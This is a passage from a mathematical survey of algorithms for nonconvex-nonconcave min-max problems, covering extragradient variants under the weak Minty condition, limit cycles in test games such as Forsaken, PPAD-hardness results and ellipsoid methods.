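‖z⁺ − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2αγ⟨F(z̄), z − z*⟩ + α²γ²‖F(z̄)‖².

Since z = z̄ + γF(z), the weak Minty inequality at z̄ yields

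⟨F(z̄), z − z*⟩ ≥ γ⟨F(z̄), F(z)⟩ − ρ‖F(z̄)‖².

If γ ≤ 1/L, Lipschitz continuity gives ‖F(z̄) − F(z)‖ ≤ ‖F(z)‖. Squaring both sides and cancelling ‖F(z)‖² leaves ⟨F(z̄), F(z)⟩ ≥ ½‖F(z̄)‖². Put together,

‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − αγ(γ − 2ρ − αγ)‖F(z̄)‖².

The distance to z* shrinks if α < 1 − 2ρ/γ. Such an α exists only if γ > 2ρ, and since γ is at most 1/L, the method can handle every ρ < 1/(2L).

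The trial step must therefore stay long, which is what ruled out shrinking it against noise. The real step must be short, because αγ is subtracted in the bracket. The best choice is α = ½ − ρ/γ. With γ = 1/L, summing over the run then gives

min over k ≤ K of ‖F(z̄_k)‖ ≤ 2L‖z_0 − z*‖/((1 − 2ρL)√(K + 1)).

When ρ = 0, this is the extragradient bound under the Minty condition, with α = ½ and evaluated at the trial points. The constant tends to infinity as ρL approaches ½.

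The bound concerns trial points because the iterates themselves may not approach a solution. On f(x) = Lx²/2 with γ = 1/L, the trial point lands on the solution, where F is zero, so the real step has length zero and the iterate never moves. For γ < 1/L, Pethick and colleagues prove that the iterates converge to a single point, as under the Minty condition, if every stationary point satisfies the inequality.

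The same inequality explains why Choudhury and Loizou's guarantee for weak Minty problems covers only starting points near the solution. With their α = ½, the decrease is (γ/4)(γ − 4ρ)‖F(z̄)‖². The trial step γ must therefore stay above 4ρ throughout the run, but it shrinks where the gradient is large.

### A linear game that attains the limit

Consider

f(x, y) = −(a/2)x² + bxy + (a/2)y²

with one real number for each player, no constraints and a, b > 0. The operator is F(z) = (−ax + by, −bx − ay), so ⟨F(z), z⟩ = −a‖z‖² and ‖F(z)‖² = (a² + b²)‖z‖². Hence L² = a² + b², and the weak Minty inequality holds with equality everywhere for ρ = a/L². Take L = 5 and a = 1, so that b = √24 ≈ 4.9, ρ = 0.04 and ρL = 0.2.

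The Minty product is negative everywhere except at the origin, so the exact flow spirals outwards, and gradient descent-ascent diverges for every step size. For EG+ with γ = 1/L, each step multiplies the squared distance to the origin by

1 − 2α(1 + ρL)(1 − 2ρL − α) = 1 − 2.4α(0.6 − α).

| α | Factor on squared distance | Distance after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
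| 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.0017 |
| 0.3 | 0.784 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The threshold α = 0.6 is exactly 1 − 2ρ/γ. The general inequality holds with equality in this game, so the proof's bound on α is tight. Reducing γ does not make ordinary extragradient (α = 1) converge, because its factor, with r = γL, is 1 + 0.4r − 0.84r² + 0.4r³ + r⁴, which exceeds 1 for every r > 0.

EG+ converges here to the origin, which is a poor solution. The game is Lee and Kim's test game with other constants, and again the origin maximizes f in x and minimizes it in y, the opposite of what the players want. A weak Minty solution, unlike a Minty solution, need not be a saddle point, and this game has no saddle point, since for any fixed y the first player can push f to −∞. Convergence theorems under the weak condition therefore guarantee a stationary point, but that point may be bad for both players. If the players'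 incentives matter, an algorithm that diverges on this game arguably does better than EG+.

### From 1/(8L) to 1/(2L)

Diakonikolas and colleagues used γ = 1/L and α = ½ and proved convergence for ρ < 1/(8L). By the inequality above, the same steps work for every ρ < 1/(4L), and shrinking α extends the range toward 1/(2L). Pethick and colleagues proved this and used the linear game to show that the trade-off between α and ρ is exact. For γ = 1/L and any α, EG+ fails to converge on some problem with ρL = (1 − α)/2.

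They also show how to set α during the run, without extra gradients. The weak Minty inequality at z̄ confines z* to one side of a hyperplane, and the trial step is long enough to leave z on the other side. The real step can then be the projection of z onto the hyperplane, which corresponds to

α = ⟨F(z), F(z̄)⟩/‖F(z̄)‖² − ρ/γ.

On the linear game this is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, the best value in the table. Also adjusting γ helps on games that cycle, which the next section covers.

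A trial step longer than 1/L does not allow a larger ρ on every L-Lipschitz problem. Gorbunov and colleagues prove that for ρ ≥ 1/(2L) and any pair of step sizes there is a problem on which extragradient fails to converge. Two games already used here show why. If γ > 1/L, the trial point overshoots the minimum of Lx²/2, the gradient there has the wrong sign, and the real step moves away from the minimum. If γ ≤ 1/L, the method diverges on the linear game with ρL = ½, whatever the value of α. *Weaker MVI Condition* (Fan, Li and Chen, 2024) shows that for γ < 1/L the condition in the proof can be relaxed slightly, from ρ < γ/2 to ρ < γ/(1 + γL). The two conditions agree at γ = 1/L.

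Constraints need a new formulation, because F does not vanish at a solution on the boundary. Pethick and colleagues require ⟨v, z − z*⟩ ≥ −ρ‖v‖² for every v that is the sum of F(z) and a vector pointing out of the feasible set at z. The trial point is now a projection, z̄ = proj(z − γF(z)), and the real step is

z⁺ = z − αγv̄, where v̄ = (z − z̄)/γ − F(z) + F(z̄).

The vector v̄ is one of the admissible v at z̄, so the proof still works with v̄ in place of F(z̄), under the same limits on α and ρ. Each iteration takes one projection instead of two. The trial points stay feasible, but z⁺ may leave the set, so F must be defined there too. Evaluating F at the nearest feasible point always ensures this and keeps L unchanged. In the ratio game with ε = 0.49, the vectors pointing out of the square only make the inequality easier to satisfy, so ρL ≈ 0.02 still holds and α may be as large as 0.96.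 Diakonikolas and colleagues had used the ratio game as motivation, but their algorithm handled only unconstrained problems. The method of Pethick and colleagues was the first with a convergence proof under the weak Minty condition that applied to the game.

The optimistic version matches the range with one new gradient per iteration. *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* analyzes

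z_{k+1} = z_k − γ((1 + α)F(z_k) − F(z_{k−1})),

and proves a best-iterate rate of order 1/√K for the residual if γ > 2ρ and γL ≤ (1 − α)/(1 + α). Any ρ < 1/(2L) is admissible if α is small enough. For ρL = 0.2, α must stay below 3/7.

On linear games, the optimistic method converges for larger ρ than its theorem guarantees. In one test at ρ = 1/(2L), it converged while the extragradient variants did not. A calculation on the game above explains why. When α is small, the optimistic method converges for every γ between ρ and 1/L, so it works for ρ up to 1/L. This advantage does not extend to nonlinear problems in general, since Gorbunov and colleagues prove the same 1/(2L) barrier for the optimistic method, again for any pair of steps.

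### Longer exploration and inner solvers

The barrier at 1/(2L) belongs to methods with one trial step per iteration. Fan and colleagues take several, each starting from the previous trial point, and then make the real step from z with the gradient at the last one. With n trial steps of length 1/(nL), the admissible range is

ρL < 1 − (1 + 1/n)^(−n),

which is ½ for n = 1, 5/9 for n = 2 and tends to 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 as n grows. Unequal steps go further. Two steps of about 0.52/L and 0.64/L reach 0.583, and in numerical experiments four steps reached at least 0.657. Each iteration costs n + 1 gradients, so the gain from ½ to 0.583 costs three gradients per iteration and not two.

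Alacaoglu, Kim and Wright (2024), in *Revisiting Inexact Fixed-Point Iterations for Min-Max Problems*, reach every ρ < 1/L, with or without constraints. Their starting point is the implicit step, whose trial point solves z̄ = z − γF(z̄). Repeating the proof without constraints, ⟨F(z̄), z − z̄⟩ is now exactly γ‖F(z̄)‖², where extragradient could guarantee only half of that. So

⟨F(z̄), z − z*⟩ ≥ (γ − ρ)‖F(z̄)‖²,

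and the condition on the trial step falls from γ > 2ρ to γ > ρ. The real step must again be shorter than the trial step. Moving the fraction α = 1 − ρ/γ of the way to z̄ lowers the squared distance to z* by at least (γ − ρ)²‖F(z̄)‖². Earlier analyses moved the whole way, α = 1, which is safe only for γ ≥ 2ρ, and this is how they came to stop at 1/(2L).

The equation for z̄ has no closed form, but for γ < 1/L it is a strongly monotone problem, so a standard method solves it at a geometric rate. The accuracy must rise slowly with the iteration number k, and the number of inner iterations that they prescribe is

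4·(1 + γL)/(1 − γL)·log(8(k + 1)log²(k + 2)),

with two evaluations of F each. For the ratio game with ε = 0.1, where ρL ≈ 0.84, one could take γL = 0.92. At k = 100 the formula then prescribes about 940 inner iterations for a single outer step. The total number of gradients for a residual of δ is still of order 1/δ² up to logarithms, but the constant grows without limit as ρL approaches 1.

At ρ = 1/L, the implicit step may not have a solution. For example, F(z) = −Lz satisfies the weak condition with ρ = 1/L, but for γ = 1/L the equation z̄ + γF(z̄) = z becomes 0 = z, which has no solution unless z is stationary. Fan and colleagues point out that F(z) = Lz and F(z) = −Lz both satisfy the condition once ρ ≥ 1/L. They conjectured that 1/L is the limit for first-order methods, but there is no proof.

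The usefulness of the wider range depends on whether real problems fall within it. Alacaoglu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown the weak Minty condition or negative comonotonicity to hold for problems from generative or adversarial machine learning. The known examples are interaction dominant problems, some reinforcement learning games and constructed test cases.

### Best iterate and last iterate

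All the rates under the weak Minty condition are for the best point of a run or a randomly chosen one. The plateau game satisfies the weak condition with any ρ and is a counterexample to such rates for the last iterate of these fixed-step methods. A last-iterate rate requires the two-point condition. The table gives the largest admissible ρL for each method.

| Method | Condition | ρL below | Rate holds for | Residual after K gradients, up to logarithms |
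|---|---|---|---|---|
| EG+, first proof | weak Minty | 1/8 | best trial point | 1/√K |
| EG+ with small α, optimistic version | weak Minty | 1/2 | best point | 1/√K |
| Two trial steps | weak Minty | 0.583 | best trial point | 1/√K |
| Many trial steps | weak Minty | 0.632 | best trial point | 1/√K |
| Inexact implicit steps | weak Minty | 1 | best iterate | 1/√K |
| Extragradient | two-point | 1/8 | last iterate | 1/√K |
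| Optimistic gradient | two-point | 5/62 | last iterate | 1/√K |
| Inexact implicit steps with anchoring | two-point | 1 | last iterate | 1/K |

Gorbunov and colleagues proved the last-iterate results for extragradient and the optimistic method. Fan and colleagues cite the extragradient result as covering weak Minty problems, but the theorem assumes negative comonotonicity. Its limit of 1/8 on ρL is close to the largest possible when the trial and real steps are equal. On the linear game, which is negatively comonotone with the same ρ, extragradient with equal steps diverges for every γ once ρL exceeds about 0.136.

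The two-point condition also excludes many problems that the weak Minty condition admits. Gorbunov and colleagues recall that the stationary points of a negatively comonotone operator form a convex set, so a problem with two isolated stationary points cannot satisfy the two-point condition. The operator x(x − 1)² from the opening section has two, at 0 and 1, and it satisfies even the Minty condition. For such problems the weak condition still gives a best-iterate rate, but the algorithm cannot always identify the best iterate. With constraints and inexact implicit steps, the residual in the theorem involves the exact solution of the inner problem, which the algorithm never computes. Alacaoglu and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the target accuracy in advance and changing the inner solver slightly.

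## Forsaken and other games with limit cycles

Under the weak Minty condition, gradient play can settle into a loop that contains no stationary point, even if the game has a saddle point. The Minty condition rules out loops that attract every nearby trajectory of the gradient flow, but not all loops.

A closed orbit of the flow dz/dt = −F(z) is a trajectory that returns to its starting point and so repeats forever. It is a limit cycle if at least one other trajectory spirals toward it as time runs forwards or backwards. The cycle is attracting if every trajectory that starts close enough approaches it, and repelling if all of them move away. The circular orbits of the game xy are not limit cycles, because the orbits near each circle are circles too.

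If z* is a Minty solution, the flow never increases the distance to z*. Along a closed orbit this distance returns to its starting value after each period, so it must be constant, and the orbit lies on a sphere of some radius R around z*. A trajectory that starts near the orbit but inside the sphere has a distance to z* that is below R and never increases, so it cannot converge to the orbit. The orbit is therefore not attracting.

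The Minty condition still allows a cycle that attracts only from outside. For example, if dr/dt = −r(r − 1)², where r is the distance to z*, trajectories that start outside the circle r = 1 converge to it, and those that start inside converge to z*. Extragradient with a constant step below 1/L does not stay near the circle, because its residual goes to zero under the Minty condition.

### The Forsaken game

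Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, gave the standard example. (This is Ya-Ping Hsieh, not the Yu-Guan Hsieh who proposed the unequal step sizes for noisy gradients.) The game is

f(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), with φ(t) = t²/4 − t⁴/2 + t⁶/6,

with one real number for each player and no constraints. Its operator is F(z) = (y − 0.45 + φ′(x), −x + φ′(y)), and the only stationary point is about (0.078, 0.412). The Jacobian there has eigenvalues 0.045 ± 0.91i, so trajectories that start nearby spiral in and lose about a quarter of their distance per turn.

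Trajectories that start farther out never arrive. With r² = x² + y², the flow gives

d/dt ½r² = 0.45x − r²/2 + 2(x⁴ + y⁴) − (x⁶ + y⁶).

The right side is positive on the whole circle r² = 1.3 and negative on the whole circle r = 2, so trajectories enter the ring between the two circles and cannot leave it. The ring contains no stationary point, so by the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem these trajectories approach a closed orbit, which gives an attracting cycle. Trajectories move inwards near the stationary point and outwards on the circle r² = 1.3, so the same theorem with time reversed gives a repelling cycle between the point and that circle. Trajectories that start outside this repelling cycle cannot reach the stationary point.

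The published proof needs repair. It replaces 0.45 by 0.5 and uses the circles r² = 4/3 and r² = 2, but the flow points the wrong way at some points of both circles, such as (1, 1), where it points outwards. With 0.5, the stationary point would also repel nearby trajectories. The conclusion holds with 0.45 and the two circles given earlier in this section.

The stationary point that Hsieh and colleagues call desirable is desirable only in a limited sense. The second derivative of f in y is +0.37 there, so the maximizing player is at a local minimum and could raise f by about 0.3 by moving to y ≈ 1.3. The point is therefore not a saddle point, and since no other point is stationary, the game has no saddle point. Forsaken can test whether a method reaches a stationary point, but not whether it finds an equilibrium.

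### When methods converge to sets without a stationary point

Forsaken illustrates a general theorem about attractors. An attractor of the flow is a bounded closed set that the flow maps onto itself and that draws in all trajectories from some neighborhood at a uniform rate. An attracting cycle is an attractor that contains no stationary point. Hsieh and colleagues prove that, for any probability below 1, a run converges to an attractor with at least that probability if it starts close enough and its steps are small enough. The theorem covers gradient descent-ascent, the implicit method, extragradient, the optimistic method and a method that uses only values of f. It also covers versions in which the players move in turn or one player takes several steps for each step of the other.

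The assumptions are these:

- There are no constraints, f and its gradient are Lipschitz, and ⟨F(z), z⟩ ≥ 0 at every point far enough from the origin. The last condition keeps the iterates bounded.
- The errors in the gradients have mean zero and bounded variance. Exact gradients qualify.
- The steps satisfy A/k ≤ γ_k ≤ B/√(k(log k)^(1+ε)) for some positive A, B and ε. Their sum is then infinite, while the sum of their squares is finite.

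The polynomial examples are not Lipschitz on the whole plane. But the conclusion is local, so one can change f far from the cycle to meet the assumptions.

In the long run every method on the list follows the same flow, mainly because of the step sizes. Extragradient's look-ahead changes the gradient by at most γL‖F(z)‖, and so changes the position by order γ² per step. If the squared step sizes have a finite sum, all the look-aheads together move the iterate only a bounded distance, and the part of that distance still to come shrinks as the run goes on.

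This restriction stops extragradient from converging to the origin even on xy, which satisfies the Minty condition. With γ_k = 0.5/k, the distance from the origin falls by only 17% over infinitely many steps, and the players keep circling. The inward spiral that Hsieh and colleagues show for extragradient on xy requires steps whose squares have an infinite sum, such as constant steps.

A second example of theirs shows what constant steps can do. It adds a small term to xy:

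f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4).

The flow now gives d/dt ½r² = ε(y² − y⁴). Averaged over a circle of radius r, this is ε(r²/2 − 3r⁴/8), which is zero at r² = 4/3. For small ε an attracting cycle lies close to that circle, and the origin, the only stationary point, repels. Extragradient with a constant step γ adds a pull that lowers r² by about γ²r² per step. The pull balances the outward push at

r² = (4/3)(1 − γ/ε).

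The loop shrinks as γ grows and disappears when γ reaches about ε. In a run with γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, Hsieh and colleagues saw extragradient stay near the cycle, as the formula predicts.

Escaping this cycle leads to the origin, which is a bad point because f curves upwards in y there. In the experiments, Adam and its extragradient version, with default settings, converged to the origin in this game and did not reach the stationary point of Forsaken. Three methods that use second derivatives also ended in loops in Forsaken. The average iterate converged, but to a point that is not stationary.

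### PolarGame and GlobalForsaken

Pethick and colleagues built games in which they could control both the cycles and the constant ρ of the weak Minty condition. PolarGame has the operator

F(z) = (gx − y, gy + x), with g = a(r² − 1)(r² − 9/16),

on the square where |x| and |y| are at most 1.1. The flow turns at constant speed while the radius follows dr/dt = −gr. The circle r = 1 is thus an attracting cycle, r = ¾ is a repelling one, and the origin attracts everything inside r = ¾.

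Since ⟨F(z), z⟩ = gr² and ‖F(z)‖² = (1 + g²)r², the constant ρ is the largest value of −g/(1 + g²). This maximum occurs at r² = 25/32, where g = −49a/1024, so ρ ≈ 0.048a. PolarGame is a two-player game in which each player has a separate objective. It is not a minimax problem, because ∂F₁/∂y and −∂F₂/∂x differ.

GlobalForsaken is a true minimax problem:

f(x, y) = xy + ψ(x) − ψ(y), with ψ(t) = t²/3 − t⁴/3 + 2t⁶/21,

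where |x| and |y| are at most 4/3. The function ψ is positive except at 0, so the origin is a global saddle point. It is not a Minty solution, because ⟨F(z), z⟩ = −2/21 at (1, 0). On the whole plane, the flow has an attracting cycle between the circles r = √1.5 and r = 2 and a repelling cycle inside the smaller one. This game shows more than Forsaken does, since the point that the cycles shield is the equilibrium that both players want.

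The table compares four methods on exact gradients. Extragradient, EG+ and AdaptiveEG+ use the trial step 1/L. The real step of EG+ is half as long as its trial step, while AdaptiveEG+ recomputes the length of its real step at every iteration by the projection formula in the previous section. CurvatureEG+ also adapts the trial step.

| Game | ρ | L | ρL | Cycles | Ends on a loop | Converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
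| PolarGame, a = 1 | 0.048 | 18.5 | 0.89 | attracting r = 1, repelling r = ¾ | extragradient, EG+ | CurvatureEG+ |
| PolarGame, a = ¾ | 0.036 | 13.9 | just under 0.5 | same | extragradient | EG+, AdaptiveEG+, CurvatureEG+ |
| PolarGame, a = ⅓ | 0.016 | 6.3 | 0.10 | same | none | all four |
| GlobalForsaken | 0.120 | 3.0 | 0.36 | one attracting, one repelling | none | all four |
| Forsaken, on a square of half-width 1.5 | at least 0.478 | 12.4 | at least 5.9 | one attracting, one repelling | extragradient, EG+, AdaptiveEG+ | CurvatureEG+ |

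The results for Forsaken and GlobalForsaken, and for CurvatureEG+ at a = 1, come from runs by Pethick and colleagues. The results for extragradient and EG+ on PolarGame come from a calculation. The game is rotationally symmetric, so each step multiplies r by a factor that depends only on r. For a = 1, runs that start at r = 1 drift slightly inwards until r ≈ 0.96 for extragradient and r ≈ 0.93 for EG+. For a = ¾, extragradient narrowly fails to converge and circles at r ≈ 0.89. AdaptiveEG+ has no entry for a = 1 because its theorem requires ρL < ½.

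### Taking the trial step from the local Jacobian

The limit ρ < 1/(2L) comes from the longest trial step that the proof allows, γ = 1/L. But the proof uses the constant L only to compare F at the current point z with F at the trial point z̄. If a step size γ satisfies

γ‖F(z̄) − F(z)‖ ≤ ‖z̄ − z‖

at this one pair of points, then ⟨F(z̄), F(z)⟩ ≥ ½‖F(z̄)‖² as before, and the weak Minty inequality gives

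⟨F(z̄), z − z*⟩ ≥ (γ/2 − ρ)‖F(z̄)‖².

The right side is positive if ρ < γ/2. This bound depends on the step size actually used, which can be much larger than 1/L where F changes slowly.

CurvatureEG+ looks for such a step in each iteration:

1. It starts with γ = ν/‖JF(z)‖, where JF(z) is the Jacobian of F at the current point, the norm is its largest singular value, and ν is slightly below 1.
2. It computes z̄ and tests whether γ‖F(z̄) − F(z)‖ ≤ ν‖z̄ − z‖. If the test fails, it multiplies γ by a fixed factor below 1 and tries again.
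3. It takes the real step as AdaptiveEG+ does, with the accepted γ.

The search always ends, and the first guess usually passes close to a solution, because the Jacobian describes F accurately there. Computing the norm is an eigenvalue problem that requires only Jacobian-vector products. The method still takes a bound on ρ as input.

PolarGame with a = 1 shows how much this can help. L = 18.5 comes from the corners of the square, and iterates that start near the cycles never go there. Between the two cycles the Jacobian norm is at most about 1.5, so the first guess for γ is about 0.65 or more, compared with 1/L = 0.054. The condition ρ < γ/2 requires only γ > 0.096. Even plain extragradient escapes both cycles with a constant step of 0.2.

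The method works on Forsaken, but without a guarantee. Pethick and colleagues found a point on the square where the inequality requires ρ ≥ 0.478, so the step size γ must exceed 0.95. The Jacobian norm near the stationary point is 1.42, which limits the first guess for γ to about 0.70, and the search can only reduce it. The convergence theorem therefore does not explain the successful runs, which are evidence only about the starting points tried.

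*Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* reports a similar success on Forsaken with a step-size rule that takes less computation. The rule estimates the local Lipschitz constant from the last two gradients and never increases the step. The method reached the stationary point faster than CurvatureEG+, while methods with fixed steps of at most 1/L failed. Its theorem does not apply either, because in the notation used here the theorem requires a final step above 4ρ ≥ 1.9, and the rule cannot give a step above 1.72 near the stationary point.

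### Runs with noise

GlobalForsaken is harder to solve with noise. Pethick and colleagues added Gaussian errors to the gradients and ran extragradient with both step sizes equal to 1/k. The iterates cycled, consistent with the theorem on attractors. A variant that kept the trial step size at 1/L and shrank only the update step size escaped the attracting cycle.

The theorem does not cover this variant because the variant's trial point never approaches the current point. As the real steps shrink, the method follows a different flow, dz/dt = −F(z − γF(z)), which has the same equilibrium at the origin but may have no cycles. On PolarGame, the new flow has no cycles once γ exceeds roughly ρ. Pethick and colleagues proposed the variant as a heuristic. Convergence was later proved for the version with a corrected trial point, which is described with the noisy methods.

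### Cycling in larger problems

All these games have two variables. The existence proofs for Forsaken and GlobalForsaken depend on the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, which holds only in the plane, and the proofs don't establish how common such cycles are in a network with millions of weights. The cycles don't depend on special coefficients, however, because attracting cycles like these survive small changes to f, unlike the circles of xy. Hsieh and colleagues left open whether such cycles occur in large-scale training. To demonstrate one, an experiment would have to show that the weights repeatedly return close to earlier values, since an oscillating loss curve is not enough evidence. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for a large network.

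Much recent work still uses these small games. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) finds that gradient descent-ascent with momentum also converges to limit cycles on one such test function. Choudhury and Loizou report an advantage for their gradient-dependent steps on the unconstrained GlobalForsaken game.

Two papers from 2026 modify Forsaken. *Beyond First-Order Methods for ℓ_p-Structured Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities* replaces 0.45 with 1.5 so that the game has a weak Minty solution. On this version, an anchored extragradient method converges more slowly than the paper's own methods, and the anchored method's residual oscillates. *Mirror Descent-Type Algorithms for the Variational Inequality Problem with Functional Constraints* adds the constraint x² + 4y² ≤ 1. This makes the test easier in one respect, because the attracting cycle found above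 lies outside the ellipse.

Reports on larger models describe oscillation, but not closed orbits. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) follows image classifiers on CIFAR-10 while an attacker perturbs their inputs. The loss falls almost steadily at first, then begins to oscillate at about the same time as the sharpness (a measure of the loss's curvature). Over longer periods the loss keeps falling, so the training is not periodic.

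In *Controlled-Minimax*, Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026) show a baseline that circles forever with constant amplitude on the Dirac-GAN, a game with one parameter per player. To fix this, they model training as a second-order system, like a moving body, and add friction. They report that this suppresses oscillations in StyleGAN2-ada, a large image generator. Their theorem proves less than they conclude from it, because every point with zero velocity is a rest point in their equations. The exponential decay of the velocity therefore shows that the parameters stop moving, but not that they stop at a stationary point of the game.

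*Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for instability in GANs. A GAN with a standard transformer architecture diverged when they trained it. They attribute much of the difficulty to the objective, which requires only that the generated images have the right distribution. Infinitely many mappings from noise to images satisfy this, so the generator keeps drifting among them. Penalizing the distance between each noise input and its output selects one mapping, and with this penalty they trained a model that generates 256 × 256 ImageNet images in a single step with an FID of 2.38. Drift among equally good solutions is not a limit cycle, so an algorithm designed to escape cycles would not necessarily stop it.

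## Checking the condition and solving problems that satisfy it

Particular algorithms fail on the games with limit cycles, but smooth minimax problems in general are hard for every algorithm. Unless a widely believed conjecture of complexity theory is false, no polynomial-time algorithm finds even an approximate first-order solution of every such problem. The Minty condition removes this obstacle, and Anagnostides and colleagues show that it allows algorithms whose running time depends exponentially better on accuracy than extragradient's. Deciding whether a problem satisfies the condition is intractable in general.

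### Why some condition is needed

A saddle point need not exist, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) therefore seek a weaker solution, a point where neither player can improve f by more than ε with a move of length at most δ. Such a point always exists if δ is below √(2ε/L), because a projected gradient descent-ascent step maps the feasible set continuously into itself and so has a fixed point. Finding an approximate fixed point is equivalent to finding such a solution.

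They prove that this task is PPAD-complete. PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to the following one: given one end of a path in a huge directed graph made of separate paths and cycles, find another end. A second end must exist, but the path to it can be exponentially long. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every other problem in the class reduces to it. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game is also PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

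They also proved the lower bound on gradient queries from the opening section, which is exponential in the dimension d. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture, and the bound holds even when L and 1/ε grow only polynomially with d. For minimization, projected gradient descent needs on the order of L/ε queries if f is bounded, because every gradient step lowers f and a bounded function can fall only so far. A general minimax problem has no such decreasing quantity, but the Minty condition supplies one, the distance to z*.

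The hard instances rest on a simple device. Take any vector field V on a cube and let

f(x, y) = ⟨V(x), x − y⟩.

The maximizing player moves along −V(x), and the minimizing player moves along −V(x) plus a term proportional to x − y. If a constraint keeps x and y close together, that term is negligible, so both players follow −V and a local solution gives an approximate Stampacchia solution for V. Since V can be any field, it can encode a PPAD-hard problem.

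The constraint that ties x to y is a weakness, because in most applications each player chooses freely from their own set. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) removes it and proves PPAD-hardness on the hypercube. The proof makes many copies of each pair of variables and adds a penalty M_i‖x_i − y_i‖² to the i-th copy, with weights M_i spread evenly over a range of negative and positive values. For any unwanted gradient term, the penalty nearly cancels it in some of the copies. Those copies then either carry the correct values of a logic circuit or contain the solution of a hard linear variational inequality, and finding either one is PPAD-hard. The result holds for 1/ε and L polynomial in d, so no method can run in time polynomial in d, L and 1/ε unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time.

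According to *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024), the problem is PPAD-hard even for bilinear f, which is convex in x and concave in y, when the two players have different constraints on the pair (x, y). The algorithms below instead assume one fixed convex feasible set.

### An ellipsoid around the Minty solutions

Under the Minty condition, extragradient needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to reach a gap of ε, which is exponential in the number of correct digits. An algorithm that Anagnostides and colleagues introduced in 2025 takes time polynomial in d, log(1/ε) and log L.

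It builds on the ellipsoid method, a classical way of finding a point in a convex set. The method starts with a ball that contains the set. At each step it draws a plane through the center of the current ellipsoid, keeps the half that contains the set, and encloses that half in a smaller ellipsoid. In d dimensions, each step multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(5d)).

The algorithm closes in on the Minty solutions because they form a convex set, while the Stampacchia solutions need not. Since Minty solutions are hard to recognize, the algorithm tests whether each center is an approximate Stampacchia solution and stops at the first one that is. This test is easy because computing the gap at a point only requires minimizing a linear function over the feasible set.

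Suppose the center a fails the test. The Minty inequality at a is ⟨F(a), a − z*⟩ ≥ 0, so every Minty solution z* lies on one side of the plane through a, perpendicular to F(a), or on the plane itself. This cut is too weak for the method because z* can lie exactly on the plane. On f = xy it always does, because F(a) is perpendicular to a − z*, which is also why gradient descent-ascent spirals outwards.

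A cut that passes through z* can make the method fail because the set of Minty solutions can be a single point, which has no volume. The ellipsoid can then shrink towards zero volume without its center ever coming near a solution. Anagnostides and colleagues ran the method with the plain cuts on the square [−1, 1]² for 1,293 iterations. The ellipse's short axis fell below 1.5 × 10⁻²¹⁹, yet every center had a gap of at least 0.519.

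The field F(z) = 8(y, −x) shows how this can happen. It equals (0, 1) at (−⅛, 0) and (0, −1) at (⅛, 0), so both cuts run along the x-axis, through the solution at the origin. An ellipse can collapse onto that axis while its center jumps between these two points, where F has length 1. The centers in their run also alternate between x = ⅛ and x = −⅛. They call the run strong computational evidence, but it is not quite a proof because it determines F only at the centers it visited.

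### The trial step gives the cut some room

The remedy is a trial step. From the center a, the algorithm computes ã = a − F(a)/(2L), projected onto the feasible set if necessary, and cuts through a with the plane perpendicular to F(ã). Without constraints, the Minty inequality at ã gives

⟨F(ã), a − z*⟩ ≥ ⟨F(ã), a − ã⟩ ≥ ‖F(a)‖²/(4L).

This step of the extragradient proof uses the Minty inequality and then the Lipschitz bound. The right side is positive unless a is stationary, so z* lies strictly inside the remaining half. For the objective xy, where L = 1, the new plane is 0.45‖a‖ from the origin instead of passing through it.

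With constraints, let B bound ‖F‖, and suppose that the feasible set contains a ball of radius 1 and lies in a ball of radius R around the same center. If the gap at a exceeds ε, the inner product ⟨F(ã), a − z*⟩ is at least ε²L/(B + 4RL)². No cut then removes a small neighborhood of z* within the feasible set. The algorithm can compute the positive volume of this neighborhood in advance, and the ellipsoid's volume cannot fall below it. The search therefore reaches an approximate solution in O(d² log(1/ε)) steps for fixed R, B and L.

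For any Minty problem with the constants of the polynomial game (L ≈ 90, ‖F‖ ≤ 14.4, the square [−1, 1]²) and a target gap of 10⁻⁶, the ellipsoid bound of Anagnostides and colleagues is about 860 iterations, each with two evaluations of F. The general extragradient bound, starting from the corner, is about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ iterations. Lowering the target to 10⁻¹² adds about 550 iterations to the ellipsoid bound and multiplies the extragradient bound by 10¹².

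Soleymani, Farina and Jaillet (2026), in *Resolvent Ellipsoid for Minty Set Inclusions*, replace the trial step with an implicit step a⁺ = a − ηF(a⁺). Every Minty solution then lies on one side of the plane through a perpendicular to a − a⁺, at a distance of at least ‖a − a⁺‖. The argument does not use Lipschitz continuity. On xy with η = ½, the implicit step gives the same cut as the trial step. The method also works for operators that assign several vectors to a point, such as the slopes of a function at a kink. It takes on the order of d² log(R²/(ηε)) implicit steps, and the theorem assumes that some solver can carry them out. This assumption is realistic for an L-Lipschitz F and η < 1/L, where each step is a strongly monotone problem, but may not be for an arbitrary nonmonotone F.

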